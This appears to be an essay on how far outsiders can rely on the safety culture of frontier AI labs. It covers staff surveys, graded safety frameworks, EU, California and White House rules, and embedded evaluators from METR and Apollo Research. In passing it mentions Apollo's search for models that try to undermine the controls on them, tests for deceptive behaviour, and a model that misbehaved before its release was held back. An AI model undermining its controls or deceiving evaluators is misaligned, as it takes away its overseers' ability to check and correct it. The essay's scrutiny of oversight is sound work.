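Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 300 think the company is careless, 600 find its reviews a nuisance and 1,100 have no strong view. If one in ten of the worried staff speaks out but only one in 200 of the annoyed staff does, the public hears from 30 people who want more caution and three who want less. The worried staff then seem to outnumber the annoyed staff by ten to one, although there are only half as many worried staff as annoyed staff.

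Staff who are annoyed by procedures are more likely to show it by skipping steps than by saying so in a resignation letter. Possible examples are the incomplete tests that Anthropic found in its 2024 compliance check and the unreviewed changes that a former xAI employee described. Neither example establishes a motive, since a team may also skip steps because it is overworked or because nobody told it about the rule.

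A good staff survey would help, but the only recent survey on anything similar is weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing company shares.

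The question covered concerns about a system's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who let a colleague exaggerate in a sales demonstration would count. The survey also covered AI workers in general, few of whom work at frontier labs. If the figure at the labs were anywhere near 82%, though, the worried group there would also be much larger than the public record suggests. The survey did not measure how many people find safety reviews a nuisance. In 2022, a survey by the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely they thought human extinction or a similar disaster was, and the typical answer was 5%, but it did not measure how they treat safety procedures.

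A more useful survey would be anonymous, run by outsiders, and given to a random sample of a lab's staff. Its questions could cover when each person last took part in a review, whether they learned anything from it, and whether they would keep it if it were up to them. Comparing the answers of rule writers, senior researchers and junior engineers would test both of Mintzberg's claims more directly than public statements do.

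The mix of people at a lab also changes as some of them leave. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked people who prioritize safety to leave these companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, such as better access to information and resources. He also runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and would like to hire some of the people he was addressing.

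If half of the 300 worried staff in the invented lab took his advice, and the lab replaced them with people who held the same mix of views as its original staff, the worried share would fall from 15% to about 9%. How much this would matter depends on whether those who left had been changing any decisions. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race and focused on making their own work as safe as they could. If so, their departure might matter less than it seems, because their convictions were not slowing the company. But researchers' objections helped lead OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody could have raised those objections without being there to see the model misbehave.

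## Can people outside a lab rely on its culture?

Researchers at a lab can see how colleagues react when someone asks to delay a launch, but regulators, customers and the public can't. Even if shared belief could replace every review inside the lab, outsiders would have to take that belief on trust. A merger, a new chief executive or a year of fast hiring could weaken it without their noticing, because companies don't announce that their employees care less about safety than they used to.

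Written commitments can weaken too, but anyone can compare the old text with the new. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted this change in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that Google DeepMind had also made some of its commitments vaguer.

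### Grading companies on what they write

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, published their study in December 2025. They graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas, and a second scored the fourth, governance. Two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

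Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

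Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on one criterion, a strong risk culture. The table shows the three best results.

| Company | Risk culture | Overall | What earned the risk culture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | 16% | Statements about building awareness of risk into daily work, interviewing engineers about early warning signs and holding safety drills |
| Anthropic | 50% | 34% | A commitment to compulsory training in information security |
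| xAI | 50% | 16% | A statement that it may ask employees how they expect AI to develop |

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they graded what companies had written about their culture. xAI also got 50% for its leaders' commitment, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Former employees have since described the company very differently. The researchers acknowledge that their scores may be too low for a careful company with little documentation and too high for a careless one with good documentation. They see no way to tell the two apart without independent audits.

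Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all labs have a strong safety culture. If 95% of those labs and 90% of the others write that they take safety seriously, reading that statement raises the chance that a lab's culture is strong from 50% to only 51%. An action that careless labs rarely take is much stronger evidence. If 40% of the labs with a strong culture but only 10% of the others let an outsider publish criticism of them, seeing a lab do so raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

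Asking companies directly also has limits. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent AI companies a questionnaire, one declined to describe its technical safety teams or give their size, calling the matter confidential.

### How the nuclear industry examines culture

Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency popularized the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It recommends combining surveys with interviews, group discussions, observation and document review. Staff can easily give the expected answers on a survey, but it is harder for a whole team to pretend for a week while an observer sits in on its meetings.

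In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the plant shut for two years, and the owner had to address the plant's safety culture as well as the lid. Today, if a plant's record gets bad enough, the commission expects an independent group to assess the plant's culture, and its own inspectors review the result. The commission's policy statement on safety culture is not itself a binding regulation.

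An outside body could survey a lab in a similar way. Suppose it asks 200 randomly chosen staff whether they would hesitate to request a delay before a launch, and 30% say yes. If 40% say yes a year later, the change is just large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. A rise to 35% could easily be chance. A survey of this size would detect a sharp decline in the culture, but would miss a slow one until it had gone on for some time.

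Surveys become less reliable once their results have consequences. A manager who fears a bad result can coach her team, and employees who own shares in the lab have a reason to give reassuring answers. Assessors can partly guard against this by comparing the answers with records. If nearly everyone says they are comfortable raising concerns but nobody has raised one in a year, the assessors should ask why.

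### Which duties are binding?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns. Because these are only examples, a company can sign without running a survey. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

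California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines give companies a reason to write vaguely, because a commitment that says only that the company "may consider" a measure is hard to violate.

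SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which matters for culture because employees can see what outsiders can't. But it protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so it may not cover someone like Jacob Coxon, who was not on a safety team.

The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

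On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines. Under the agreement, all six companies, including SpaceX, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) called the agreement "nonbinding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

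| Arrangement | What companies must do or have promised | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Supply a framework and promote a healthy risk culture | Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it obeys the Act |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; protect certain whistleblowers | Yes |
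| White House Accord | Form safety teams, hire auditors and involve the board | No |

The binding duties mostly concern documents, incidents and retaliation, which a court can examine. Only the code mentions culture directly. A regulator would have trouble proving that a company's culture was unhealthy, so a fine for that would be much harder to defend in court than a fine for failing to follow a framework.

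### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders who work inside a lab can see more than a regulator reading its documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. A test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

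Anthropic and OpenAI have both let such assessors in, on different terms. The table draws on each company's announcement and the conditions METR and Apollo Research published.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2026 | 15 October | 16 November |
| Assessors on site | Six staff from METR | Teams from several groups, including six people from Apollo Research for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Whatever each agreed assessment needs |
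| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Veto or delay | Anthropic cannot veto publication | OpenAI can request a delay |
| What assessors may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions |

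EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that METR's staff had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not block the evaluators' reports. This is an advance because, when Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks, every company scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings.

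OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) he still welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. One group, Transluce, explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend only six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

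Apollo Research also accepted a condition that matters for judging culture. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If ten engineers told Apollo they were afraid to ask for a delay, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo might have no document to prove it. The condition is reasonable because an engineer can be mistaken or misquoted. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would be informative. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

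None of these projects is designed to measure culture. Apollo is looking for models that try to undermine the controls on them, and METR's first assessment at Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For that assessment, METR conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). People who spend weeks in an office will learn a lot about how its staff treat danger, but the public will learn only what those visitors can put in a report.

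### What readers of METR's report could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redactions other than those it noted had been important to its conclusions. Assessors with deeper access may face heavier redaction because they see more of what a company wants to hide from its rivals.

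A committee of British MPs asked for the full report. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). He pointed out that keeping something from the public doesn't require keeping it from Parliament, and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

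Others doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. A bank, by contrast, cannot take away the legal powers of the government examiners who work inside it. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It has since taken on a larger role without gaining any new legal powers.

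### Do outsiders bring bureaucracy, and do believers resist them?

Mintzberg predicted that outside control leads to more formal procedures. SpaceX is the clearest case in his favour. Ten months after Musk dismissed safety departments, the company agreed to form a safety team and hire an auditor. Nothing suggests that its staff's concern for safety had changed in the meantime. The 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied also published their frameworks after promising governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would.

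But at least six other companies, including Mistral AI, made the same promise and had not published a framework when the study appeared. Anthropic also wrote its first policy in 2023, before the summit and any of these laws applied. No government controls these labs as closely as the dominant outsider Mintzberg had in mind. Even fairly weak outside pressure therefore seems to increase paperwork, though a company can meet a voluntary deadline with a team that has very little to do.

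Mintzberg also predicted that organizations with a strong ideology resist outsiders. Anthropic has the most pronounced mission of the three labs, and some of its conduct fits this prediction. It refused the MPs, and it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. But it also admitted METR earlier, and on broader terms, than OpenAI admitted its assessors. If ideology were the main obstacle, we would expect the reverse.

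Commercial secrecy explains the refusals at least as well, since a company with no mission would guard the same information. The two motives are hard to separate at Anthropic, because someone who believes that a careful lab must stay ahead will think helping a rival is dangerous as well as bad for business. It is also possible that a committed organisation welcomes outsiders who share its worries and keeps others at a distance, though two refusals are too few to establish this. METR's staff have spent years thinking about the same dangers as Anthropic's staff, whereas a parliamentary committee might draw conclusions that the company can't predict.

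### When an audit becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and reassure outsiders more than they should. Staff then learn to produce whatever the auditor can check, and this can replace some of the judgement the audit was supposed to protect. For example, a tester who knows that an auditor will look for a completed form has good reason to complete it, and less reason to spend an afternoon investigating a strange result that the form doesn't cover.

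There are already signs that outside audits of AI labs could miss whether safety procedures work. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for external audit, but noted that the yearly review it had promised covered only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. A lab could pass such a review by running an ineffective test on schedule. Under the White House Accord, companies are due to hire their auditors some weeks before they settle the standards for internal controls. An auditor who starts in January without agreed standards may be able to check little more than whether the documents exist.

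The best reply is that an audit can go beyond the documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. An expert with access to the evidence can disagree with the company about what it means. In its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

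METR could also compare the public version of that report with the private one. In public, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. A reviewer with a checklist would have confirmed that Anthropic had published a report on time, but would have had no reason to notice how much more confident the company sounded in public.

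This reply holds only if assessors have the expertise to disagree and the right to publish, and if somebody acts on their findings. METR cannot make Anthropic change its position on the threshold. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by about February 2027 under the company's policy. Readers will then be able to see whether the company answers METR's objection.
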